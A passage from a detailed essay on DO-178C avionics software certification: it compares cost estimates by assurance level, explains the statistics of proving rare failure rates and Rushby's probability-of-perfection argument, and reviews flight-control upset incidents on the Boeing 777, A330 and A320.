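The other two estimates come from a single report. Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, wrote it in 2009 for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, to estimate the cost of certifying future radios. The report has disappeared from Eurocontrol's website, so its figures now survive in later summaries. According to Solcept, it put Level C 54% above D and Level B 43% above C:

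1.54 × 1.43 ≈ 2.2.

The report also has a chart of how many lines of source code a developer completes per day. The numbers are small, presumably because they include the time spent on related work, such as requirements, reviews and tests.

| Level | Lines per day | Midpoint | Cost per line, relative to Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 25–64 | 44.5 | 1 |
| C | 15–40 | 27.5 | 1.6 |
| B | 8–20 | 14 | 3.2 |
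| A | 3–12 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

At the midpoints of the ranges, Level B costs 3.2 times as much as Level D, and Level A costs about 6 times as much. The ratio for B is nearly the same at the low and high ends of the ranges, but the ratio for A is 8.3 at the low ends and 5.3 at the high ends.

Suppose the fuel controller has 10,000 lines of code. At the Level D midpoint, it would take about 225 person-days. Starting from there, Level B would take about 334 person-days using Hilderman's steps, 495 using the Rockwell Collins percentages and 714 using the Rockwell Collins figures for lines per day.

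| Step | Hilderman | Rockwell Collins, percentages | Rockwell Collins, lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to C | 1.35 | 1.54 | 1.6 |
| C to B | 1.10 | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| B to A | "Quite minor" | None given | 1.9 |
| **D to B** | **1.5** | **2.2** | **3.2** |

None of the three is well supported. Solcept notes that the Rockwell Collins report referred to "industry established metrics" and "industry averages" without a known source. Hilderman cites dozens of gap analyses, each lasting two to four weeks, but these assess the work a company still has to do, not what it later spends.

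Hilderman's figures also conflict with one another. The cost increases for Levels D and C compound to 55% above the baseline, yet the same paper puts the extra cost of DO-178C at 25–40%. *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (Hilderman, 2014) had already given 20–40% for the older DO-178B and warned that DO-178C could cost more. In another publication, which Solcept also summarises, Hilderman puts the increase from Level D to Level B at 30%.

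### Why the estimates differ

Cost estimates differ partly because the baseline is imprecise. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues, 2020) cites the Rockwell Collins report for the claim that Level C can cost over 150% more than good consumer software, or more than 2.5 times as much. Solcept interprets the same report as putting Level D alone at 2.0 to 2.9 times the baseline, which would make Level C 3.1 to 4.5 times. Hilderman's figure for Level C is 1.55. The stated baseline for all of them is CMMI Level 2 or 3, but companies with the same rating can work very differently.

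The baseline also affects the cost of moving between levels, because a company pays little for a requirement it already meets. This probably explains why the estimates disagree most about the step from C to B, where independent verification begins. Hilderman argues that good companies already have independent reviews. Level C tests should also cover at least 80–90% of the code's branches, so decision coverage adds little work. A company whose programmers have always reviewed their own code would pay much more.

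A survey for NASA suggests that both kinds of company exist. Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999), in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, analysed 292 responses from people who worked with DO-178B. Among respondents, 58.5% said their companies would spend the same or almost as much on independence if the standard did not require it, but 30% said they would spend substantially less or nothing.

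Cost also depends on the supplier's experience. Electronic Design's *DO-178B* quotes Hilderman, then at the software company Enea, as saying that new suppliers thought DO-178B added 50–100% to development costs, while knowledgeable ones said 20%. On those figures, a beginner would pay 1.25 to 1.67 times as much as an expert for software at the same level, which is comparable to the difference between Levels D and C. The NASA survey also found that the cost of independence fell as respondents gained experience, and that companies with many approvals attributed less cost to quality assurance.

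Projects also differ in size and difficulty. Solcept warns that its estimates are too low for very small projects, because documentation takes up a larger share of the work, and for very complex ones, because complexity determines the effort. Differences in difficulty are a particular problem for the lines-per-day figures, since Level A software often controls the flight of an airplane, while Level D software may only record maintenance data. Flight control code would probably take longer to write even if both programs had the same level, so some of the difference in output may have nothing to do with DO-178C.

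Finally, people count different things as the cost of certification. Hilderman counts only software, but says the main extra cost of a Level A system is redundant hardware. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification costs at Rockwell Collins exceeded product development costs for the first time, partly because of the hurdles to approval in several countries. That comparison treats certification and development as separate expenses, but a requirements review serves both, and a company can make certification look cheap or expensive by choosing which one to count it under.

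For a manufacturer choosing a level for one program, the percentages are a better guide than the lines per day because they are meant to hold the program constant. The evidence suggests that Level B costs about twice as much as Level D, with a wide margin either way. Hilderman's view that Level A adds little to the cost of Level B is harder to accept. In the NASA survey, about three-quarters of respondents with Level A experience called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive, and 71% said their companies would do substantially less of it, or none, if it were not required.

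### $25 to $100 a line

The cost is also commonly expressed in dollars per line of code. Uchenick, in *Coverity*, gives a range of $25 to $100, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines, and adds that the scrutiny of the most critical code can double the cost. Uchenick was a sales engineer for the code analysis tool Coverity and gives no source for the figures. Real-Time Innovations, which sells certified communication software, gives a similar figure in Avionics' *DO-178C*, "on the order of $100" per line in some cases.

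These estimates come from sellers with different commercial interests. A firm that sells a tool for reducing certification costs benefits if customers think those costs are high. A training company has some reason to reassure newcomers that DO-178C is affordable if they learn to do it properly. Either figure could still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from companies that have paid for certification.

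*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a verification tool of that name, still uses the $100 figure and derives it from an output of 3 to 12 lines per day at Level A. At $100 a line, that is $300 to $1,200 per developer per day, which is plausible for American engineers. But this covers all of the developer's work, whereas Uchenick describes the $25 to $100 as the cost of certification, so the two $100 figures may cover different amounts of work. The figure has also stayed at $100 since about 2017, although wages have risen.

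According to *ESBMC*, fully certifying a complex Level A system costs $25 million or more and takes at least five years. At $100 a line, $25 million would pay for 250,000 lines of code.

### A Level A project that overran its estimate

A Brazilian company's flight control project is a better check because the company compared its estimated effort with the actual effort. The software was for a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The project ran from June 2013 to December 2017 and met all 71 Level A objectives.

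The company made its estimate with COCOMO II, a widely used model that predicts effort from the size of a program and ratings of the team and the task. The engineers expected 140,000 lines of code:

2.94 × 140^1.1107 × 1.767 = 1,257 person-months.

The exponent is greater than 1, so doubling the size of the program more than doubles the effort. The 1.767 combines ratings for factors such as required reliability, documentation and the programmers' ability.

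The project actually took 1,780 person-months. It lasted 54 months instead of the predicted 31, with an average of 33 people instead of 41. The engineers reported a 40% error, close to the 42% overrun relative to the estimate. Their formula divides by the actual effort instead, which gives 29%.

They suspected that COCOMO II did not allow for all the reviews and tests that Level A requires. However, much of the error came from the program's growth to 170,000 lines. With that size, the same formula gives about 1,560 person-months. The engineers had also rated the schedule as tight but left the resulting 14% increase in effort out of their estimate. Including it gives about 1,780 person-months, almost exactly the real total. The match is partly luck, especially since the project took much longer than the tight schedule allowed, but the model may still have handled Level A better than its users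 thought.

The project took 270,560 hours, or about 1.6 hours per line. That is 5 lines in an eight-hour day, within the Rockwell Collins range of 3 to 12 for Level A. At the $50 an hour that Solcept uses for its conversions, each line would have cost about $80. One project can't confirm how much the cost rises from one level to the next, but it suggests that the usual figures for Level A are roughly right.

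### What the money pays for

Much of the cost comes from checking. The Brazilian project needed 12 people for requirements, 40 for design, 45 for coding, 50 for integration and 55 for verification.

Hayhurst and colleagues asked which activities were expensive, and what companies would do if DO-178B didn't require them. The table gives percentages of respondents. Only respondents with Level A experience answered the MC/DC questions, and only those who had worked on tool qualification answered the questions about it.

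| Activity | Cost small or negligible | Cost substantial | Cost prohibitive or nearly so | Would spend the same or almost as much anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC/DC | 17 | 67.5 | 7 | 24 |
| Independence | 43.5 | 47 | 1 | 58.5 |
| Traceability | Not given | 55 | Not given | 66 |
| Quality assurance | 58 | 32 | Not given | 73 |
| Tool qualification | 60 | 36 | 4 | Under 37 |

The last column matters because work that a company would do anyway is not a cost of the standard. Traceability and MC/DC are both expensive, but most companies would keep doing traceability and cut back on MC/DC, so MC/DC probably accounts for a larger share of the extra cost of Level A. These are opinions from 1999, though, and several respondents said that tools had already made MC/DC cheaper.

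Testing the low-level requirements, which starts at Level C, is another large expense. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) estimates from experience that these tests take about two days per function. With 25 lines in an average function, a program of 250,000 lines would need

250,000 ÷ 25 × 2 = 20,000 days.

The paper equates this with 50 person-years, but at 220 working days a year it is about 91. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the lines-per-day figures. If these tests alone take two days for every 25 lines, a Level C team could cover at most 12.5 lines a day and could not reach even 15 overall. Either the tests usually take less time, or the lines-per-day figures leave out some of the testers. The paper presents a way to generate such tests automatically, and a high estimate makes that method look more useful.

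Each requirement and review leads to further work. Uchenick describes a project with about 1,300 software requirements. Teams typically write one test procedure for every two to four requirements, so a project that size would need 325 to 650 procedures. People also have to review the requirements, design, code and tests against checklists.

Rework also adds to the cost. If a reviewer finds a problem in the code after the documents are finished, the team may have to revise them and repeat some of the tests. Many companies hire contractors to write the documents, and Uchenick says these contractors often add significant charges once revisions exceed an agreed number. An official at RTCA told Avionics that retesting all the software is one of the biggest costs, and that teams can avoid some retesting by showing that a change to one part does not affect the others.

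In the NASA survey, 55% of respondents had needed to update documents near the end of a project even though the changes did not affect the product's safety or maintenance. Of the 39 respondents who had received conflicting guidance from different FAA certification offices, 61% said it had caused major additional costs.

The way a team organises its work may affect effort as much as the level does. Umer compared two Level A projects at the same company. One used Scrum, which organises work in short cycles, to develop autopilot modes. The other developed a ground collision avoidance system in the traditional sequence of stages. The Scrum project took 17 hours per high-level requirement and the traditional one took 72. Verification took about 40% of the effort in both projects. Rework took 13% in the Scrum project and 22% in the traditional one.

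The number of requirements explains most of this apparent fourfold difference within a single level. The Scrum project had 74 requirements and the other had 22, so the totals were about 1,260 and 1,580 hours. A team can reduce its hours per requirement by dividing the same work into smaller requirements. The totals also seem too low. Umer describes a team of at least 27 people, and 1,260 hours shared among them would be little more than a week's work each.

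### Savings from automation

Dmitriev and colleagues tried to make certification cheaper by automating as much as possible. They generated code from models, reused the models' tests on the finished program, and checked the code with analysis tools. For a small system that disconnects an autopilot, they estimated a saving of about 50% compared with typical Level C software. Part of that saving came from doing less work, because their process met only some of the objectives and left out dealings with the certification authority.

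Newer work on automated verification offers few measured savings. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that industry surveys typically find savings of 30–50% from formal verification. Airbus has replaced some of its unit tests with mathematical proofs but has not published what this saved. Language models could make such proofs cheaper by translating written requirements into statements that a proof tool can check. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) tried to automate this translation. According to *ESBMC*, a language model combined with its verification tool reached 46.5% accuracy on specifications from Lockheed Martin, but there is no published figure for the cost saved. Language models have improved considerably since then, so accuracy is probably higher now. The saving will depend on how much of their output engineers still have to check,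 because under DO-178C a team that skips the checking must qualify the tool instead.

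## How can evidence of correctness support a claim about rare failure?

A higher assurance level requires more evidence that the software is correct, but the safety targets limit how often failures happen. A catastrophic condition, for example, should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. An extra review may find a mistake, but it doesn't measure how often the program fails, so it isn't obvious how the evidence supports the target.

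DO-178C doesn't connect evidence of correctness to a claim about rare failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes its warning that developing software to an assurance level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

A failure rate makes sense for software even though a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances recur. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The program is fixed, but its inputs come from the outside world, and nobody can predict when one will trigger a fault. Suppose the fuel controller fails only if a tank reading drops sharply just as a transfer starts. The fault is present from the first flight, but the failures come at unpredictable times.

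### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

The direct way to measure a failure rate is to run the software and wait for it to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours.

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
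| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

This requirement is ten times stricter than the FAA's figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. Even at the FAA's figure, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 11 years to produce one failure on average, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

Testers could instead count hours without failure. If software fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it survives T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a run so long that software failing at λ would have only a 5% chance of surviving it:

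e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, and 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion. Daniels and Tudor reproduce these figures from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to reach 3 billion hours.

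Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t₀ hours without failure, should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is one half, but the chance that it will run for another billion is about one in a million. An observer can give it an even chance of surviving another billion hours only after seeing it run for a billion hours without failure.

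Fixing faults as they appear improves software less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had fallen as its developers removed six bugs, and assumed that the improvement would continue at the same pace. On that assumption, reaching their target would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

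Computers are now much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that very long simulated tests have become feasible. But they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is sound and whether the tool that judges each result is right.

Since tests supply so little of the confidence, most of it has to come from somewhere else. A company's record is one possibility. If its methods have succeeded on all n previous projects, and we began with no opinion of them, the chance of success on the next is

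(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Ten successes in ten past projects give the next project an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini found this figure disappointing. They also thought it was probably optimistic, because a new project is never quite like the old ones and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

### The case against failure rates

Daniels and Tudor, who both work for software safety companies, object that the usual statistical models assume a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, which is often false. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February and starts on 1 March 2016 would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would not reveal the fault either, unless they ran on 29 February.

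The example is a good reason to distrust a count of failure-free hours, but it doesn't show that probability is unsuitable. Littlewood and Strigini also require the test conditions to represent real use, and four years without a leap day do not. Some practitioners reject failure rates, and Littlewood and Strigini reply in their 2011 article that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. Anyone who says that one set of practices produces safer software than another is making a claim about how often accidents will happen.

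Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody can demonstrate a 10⁻⁹ failure rate before an aircraft enters service. Some defenders of DO-178B cited this argument to show that the standard is right not to ask for that number. Littlewood and Strigini thought that society should instead decide openly whether to accept such software with limited confidence, set a less strict requirement, or do without it.

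### The chance that software is perfect

Building on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, Rushby proposes connecting correctness with failure rates through the probability that the software is perfect. Perfect here means that the software will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs.

Software can be correct, meaning that it does what its requirements state, without being perfect. One example is a fuel controller that exactly follows a wrong threshold in its requirements. Another is MCAS, which met its detailed requirements.

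Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can reasonably be more confident that Level A software is perfect than that Level B software is. Reviews, traceability and coverage can support this confidence because they are all ways of finding mistakes. They provide little evidence about whether a program with a mistake would fail once a year or once a century.

The chance that a program fails on some occasion has two parts:

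P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

Perfect software never fails, so the first part is zero. That leaves

P(fails) = P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect).

An assessor won't know either number exactly, but if they can set an upper limit on each, the chance of failure is at most the product of the two limits. For example, if the chance of imperfection is at most 1 in 10, and an imperfect program fails on at most 1 occasion in 100, the chance of failure is at most 1 in 1,000. Rushby warns that this is a simplified version, and that a full treatment must justify judging the two numbers separately.

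The nuclear industry has relied on the second number. Rushby describes how regulators treat the software in reactor protection systems, which shut a reactor down in an emergency. They assume the software is imperfect, setting P(imperfect) to 1, and require enough random testing to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. By the rule above, that takes about 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence. If the regulators accepted that good development reduces the chance of imperfection to 1 in 10, about 300 demands without a failure would support the same overall claim.

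In aviation, imperfect software is assumed to fail. This sets P(fails if imperfect) to 1, so the chance of failure equals the first number, the chance of imperfection. A target of 10⁻⁹ then requires that no more than one program in a billion is imperfect.

### What Level A might deliver

If Level A software really did fail less than once in a billion hours, this reasoning would imply that DO-178B achieves that extraordinary figure. Rushby doubts it, and makes a rougher estimate in three steps:

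1. No crash had been put down to software when Rushby wrote, but software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several incidents. The programs involved had run for far less than a billion hours, so the overall failure rate may be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse.
2. Manufacturers test whole systems and aircraft extensively, although they take no credit for this under DO-178B. The testing is plausibly enough to show that an imperfect program fails less than once in 1,000 hours.
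3. The chance of imperfection at Level A is then about 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

Neither input is a measurement, and the answer changes in proportion to both.

| Overall failure rate per hour | Failure rate if imperfect | Implied chance of imperfection |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ (Rushby's estimate) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |

In the third row, better system testing makes Level A look worse because the overall rate stays the same, so the more credit testing gets, the less DO-178B gets. For the same reason, if 10⁻³ is an upper limit on how often imperfect software fails, dividing the overall rate by it gives a lower limit on the chance of imperfection. The estimate should therefore be at least 10⁻⁴, not below 10⁻⁴ as Rushby states.

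The share of imperfect programs could be much higher. Manufacturers have probably certified far fewer than tens of thousands of separate Level A programs, and several programs have already contributed to incidents. If even a few of those were Level A, the share is more likely to be one in hundreds or thousands. Most of the imperfect programs would then have to fail very rarely, which is consistent with the faults that appear once in 5,000 years.

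The estimate of imperfection also reflects the safety assessment and the system requirements, which are outside DO-178B, as well as the work on the code. Perfection depends on having the right requirements, and Rushby traces essentially all the known failures of flight software to bad requirements.

### Surviving the life of a fleet

Rushby later gave up on reaching 10⁻⁹ this way. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), he calls the required chance of imperfection "completely implausible" and says no credible pair of numbers meets the target. The alternative is to start from the requirement as stated in words, that a catastrophic condition is not expected to occur in the whole life of an aircraft type.

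Let p be the chance that the software has no faults, and q the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The chance of n flights without a failure is

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ.

The second part shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. Suppose one program is known to be faulty but fails on one flight in 10 million. Its chance of never failing over 100 million flights is about 1 in 22,000. A second program has a 90% chance of being faultless, so its chance of never failing is at least 90%, even if we know nothing about how it would behave with a fault. Over the life of a fleet, evidence of correctness can therefore justify more confidence than evidence of a very low failure rate.

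A 90% chance that the software is free of faults is not enough on its own, because if authorities approved ten aircraft types on that basis, they should expect one to have faulty software. Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) uses 99% as its example. Neither figure comes from DO-178C, and the FAA's phrase "not anticipated to occur" doesn't settle which is right.

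The rest of the confidence has to come from flights without failure. Rushby uses a result by Strigini and Povyakalo that holds even if the faults behave in the worst possible way for the prediction. If p is above 90% and more than a tenth of n flights have already taken place without failure, the chance of surviving all n flights is well above p.

A test programme might include 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type might make 100 million or more over its life. But the authority doesn't need to predict all of them at once. Suppose the first ten aircraft each make four flights a day for 180 days, or 7,200 flights in total. Including the test flights, that makes 8,200, of which the 1,000 test flights are more than a tenth. If nothing goes wrong, the 8,200 flights can support a prediction about nearly 74,000 more by a larger fleet. Rushby calls this a way to "bootstrap" confidence.

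Rushby believes this is the first plausible statistical explanation of why aircraft certification works. By this explanation, certification also depends heavily on what happens afterwards. Operators must report failures, and authorities must correct faults or ground the fleet, as the FAA did with the Boeing 787 after battery problems in 2013. Rushby cites a model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. This process worked less well for the 737 MAX, which had flown about 500,000 hours before its first crash and was still flying when the second happened more than four months later.

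### The argument inside DO-178C

The probability of perfection explains how evidence of correctness could support a safety claim, but not why DO-178C's particular objectives should make perfection likely. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the reasoning behind those objectives as an assurance case, an explicit argument in which evidence supports a series of claims. They used DO-178C's own words where they could and avoided guessing at reasons it did not give.

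The main claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety for its level. At Level D, two claims support it:

- The high-level requirements properly develop the system requirements that engineers have assigned to the software.
- The finished program satisfies those high-level requirements.

Both concern correctness, while the main claim concerns safety. Connecting them requires the assumption that a separate safety process has supplied valid system requirements that include everything needed for safety, chosen the right level, and examined any derived requirements that the software team reports. If that process does its job, software that meets its requirements is safe enough. Holloway and Graydon stress that this assumption doesn't hold in general. An industry whose software developers write their own requirements would not be well served by DO-178C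 alone.

The objectives that concern confidence form a second argument beside the main one. At Level D it covers planning, the adequacy of the testing, configuration management, quality assurance and certification liaison. The higher levels build on these arguments:

- **Level C** keeps the same two-part main argument but asks more of the high-level requirements, for example that someone can verify them. The low-level requirements and the source code enter through the confidence argument.
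- **Level B** takes the whole Level C argument as a starting point. Six of its seven new objectives join the main argument, while decision coverage and the independent checks join the confidence argument.
- **Level A** adds only to the confidence argument.

Holloway's preliminary sorting of the objectives shows the same tendency. The Level C column is based on the early total of 63 objectives, and some objectives are in different rows in the final reconstruction.

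| Role of the objective | Level D | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports correctness directly | 8 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Supports confidence | 10 | 31 | 35 | 36 |
| Supplies context | 8 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

This fits the probability of perfection well, because higher levels add reasons to believe the claim but barely change the claim itself. Holloway and Graydon did not quantify those reasons because they would have had to guess how effective each objective is.

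Rushby illustrates this with an argument that rests on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all ten hold is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If a less demanding level reduced every claim to 95%, that chance would fall to 60%. If it reduced only one claim, but to 50%, the chance would fall to 46%. This suggests relaxing every claim slightly instead of neglecting one, although some claims surely matter more than others. At Level D, DO-178C instead removes the objectives for low-level requirements altogether. Rushby considers that legitimate too, because one longer step from the high-level requirements to the code replaces two shorter ones.

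The reconstruction also revealed that no objective directly requires a team to show that its high-level or low-level requirements are complete, even though DO-178C documents are supposed to be complete. Coverage analysis is worst at finding missing requirements.

### Committee judgement and its alternatives

The main objection is that committees chose the objectives without agreeing on the reasons, and the argument came later. Nobody can show from DO-178C itself that meeting 71 objectives makes perfection likely enough for Level A, or that 69 would be too few. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the wider field had also collected little hard evidence about its recommended practices. For example, nobody had recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

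Defenders reply that the objectives have worked. Aviation's accident record is good, and Rushby gives reasons to think experience is an unusually reliable guide in this industry. Airliners resemble one another, new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, and investigators study every accident. A committee of experienced engineers may well have chosen good objectives without being able to explain them. But this defence is strongest for software that resembles past software. Holloway points out that if we don't know why the guidance has worked, it is hard to predict whether it will keep working.

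Researchers can sometimes supply a reason for an objective afterwards. Rushby modelled how testing and mathematical proof together support a claim that software is correct, using invented but plausible probabilities. The value of the tests depended heavily on whether the testers could tell a right result from a wrong one. Rushby then added evidence that the specification was testable, which is much like the Level C objective that high-level requirements be verifiable. The score for how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one rose from 0.49 to 0.76, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model provides a reason for the objective that someone could check, though it doesn't prove that the objective works.

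A more radical response is to replace the list of objectives with the properties it is meant to secure. Holloway and Graydon's work contributed to the first draft of the Overarching Properties, part of an FAA effort to streamline approval. There are three:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is the behaviour that people actually need.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
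- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the specification doesn't call for does no unacceptable harm.

For the fuel system, intent would include showing that 2,000 kilograms is the right threshold. DO-178C leaves most of the work of establishing intent to other processes. Correctness would mean that the software controls the pump according to that threshold, and innocuity would mean that leftover maintenance code can't stop the pump in flight. Software with all three properties would come close to being perfect in Rushby's sense, so the approach addresses what matters for safety more directly.

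The applicant would choose the evidence and argue that it establishes the properties. This could help with software that doesn't fit DO-178C well. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA research report, applies the properties to a Level A system that uses machine learning to line an aircraft up with a runway. EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023) addresses how to judge rival standards in general.

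Some people in the certification community doubt that such broad properties are practical. An assessor can more easily check whether a team achieved decision coverage than whether its argument for innocuity is sound. People arguing for their own product also tend to look for evidence that supports their argument. Rushby recommends having several reviewers with different points of view actively search for reasons the argument might fail. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

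## Is software built to a higher level safer in practice?

Airliner software has a very good safety record. Around 2012, Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been blamed on a software error. Software has also prevented many crashes. Disoriented pilots used to fly working aircraft into the ground or mountains, and these accidents caused about half of all aviation deaths. Enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which depend on software, have largely eliminated such accidents.

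Whether Rushby's statement still holds depends on what counts as a software error. The software that pushed the 737 MAX into the dives that killed 346 people was following its detailed requirements, so the crashes don't contradict the statement if an error means code that departs from its requirements. They do contradict it if an error means dangerous behavior that the software's makers never intended.

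We also can't tell from the overall record whether Level A software is safer than Level B or C software. Incident reports are a natural place to look, because they describe what went wrong in particular programs.

### Three upsets in flight

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth when its displays warned that it was flying too fast and too slowly at the same time. The airplane pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots regained control and returned to Perth.

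The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the problem to a unit that measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) describes how the failure developed:

1. In June 2001, one accelerometer failed and began to give false high readings. The unit stopped using it.
2. The unit lost power and restarted, as it did whenever somebody shut down the aircraft's electrical system. Its software did not check the stored record of the failure.
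3. In August 2005, a second accelerometer failed.
4. The software excluded the second accelerometer but started using the first one again, and sent its false readings to the flight controls.

Every version of the software contained the mistake. Other functions hid its effects in version 3, but the developers revised those functions in version 4 to make the unit easier to repair. The certification tests never covered this sequence of failures because the test requirements did not include it.

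The ATSB reports that the developers followed DO-178A, in a way consistent with the changes then going into DO-178B. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, call the software DO-178B compliant and describe the flaw as a faulty implementation of a requirement to check the status of critical components. By their account the fault was in the code, though broken hardware triggered it and gaps in the requirements kept the tests from finding it. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Rushby, who cites the incident but holds that none of the known failures of flight software came from programming errors.

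On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three motion and air data units began sending occasional false values, including false angles of attack. If one reading differed too much from the others, the flight control computers were designed to use a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This defence failed when two false readings arrived 1.2 seconds apart. The computers pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

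The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) calls this a design limitation in the algorithm. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had all missed it. The computers seem to have done what their designers specified, so the fault lay in the requirements, and a rare hardware problem exposed it. Investigators never established what caused the false values, though one possibility was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip.

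The accident was nevertheless within the limits that the regulations allow. A330 and A340 aircraft had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known case of the flaw affecting a flight:

1 ÷ 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

That is below the 10⁻⁷ limit for a hazardous condition, which is how the ATSB classified it, but about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one. The design therefore meets the limit only if the ATSB was right that the flaw was very unlikely to cause anything worse.

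In the third case, on 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising in smooth air pitched down without a command and lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial database of US investigations, lists 22 minor injuries. In late November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that a large portion of the fleet of about 6,000 jets would need the fix.

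The suspect software was version L104, which runs on a computer that moves the elevators and ailerons. Regulators ordered airlines to stop using it, and the fix was usually to return to the previous version, L103+. According to EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), the worst case was an elevator movement that might overload the aircraft's structure. A failure that could break up an airliner is catastrophic, so under the usual rules this software would have needed Level A.

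In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), who helped write DO-178C, explains how radiation and software can both be involved in an upset. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. This is a hardware event, but designers can write software that survives it. On the A380's landing gear, for example, Daniels's team kept three copies of each critical value so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it. The official supporting information for DO-178C lists this protection and many others.

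Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind, but says this is a guess. The US investigation was still open in May 2026. Going back to the older software was enough to fix the problem, so the weakness was probably in the design of the new version. Ordinary tests against the requirements could easily miss such a weakness, because the code may work correctly until radiation changes the data.

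Incidents like these can't show which level is safer. Investigators study failures of flight control software because those failures are dangerous, while the failure of a Level D maintenance recorder may never get a public report. A count of incidents by level could make Level A look the worst even if its code had the fewest faults, so a fairer comparison would examine the code itself.

### Level A and Level B code compared

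In *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), published in the US defence software journal CrossTalk, Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reported that analysts found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between code developed to Level A and Level B of DO-178B. The UK Ministry of Defence had used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to check software for military aircraft. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and included flight controls, engine controls, fuel management and anti-skid brakes.

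An anomaly here is anything the analysis flags as wrong or suspect, such as a variable that is read before it has a value. About 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety. German gives anomaly rates by programming language. The last column below applies the 1% figure to a program of 10,000 lines, about the size assumed earlier for the fuel controller.

| Language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines | Worst | Best | Safety-related anomalies in 10,000 lines, on average |
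|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 26–167 | 500 | 12.5 (generated by a tool) | 3–17 |
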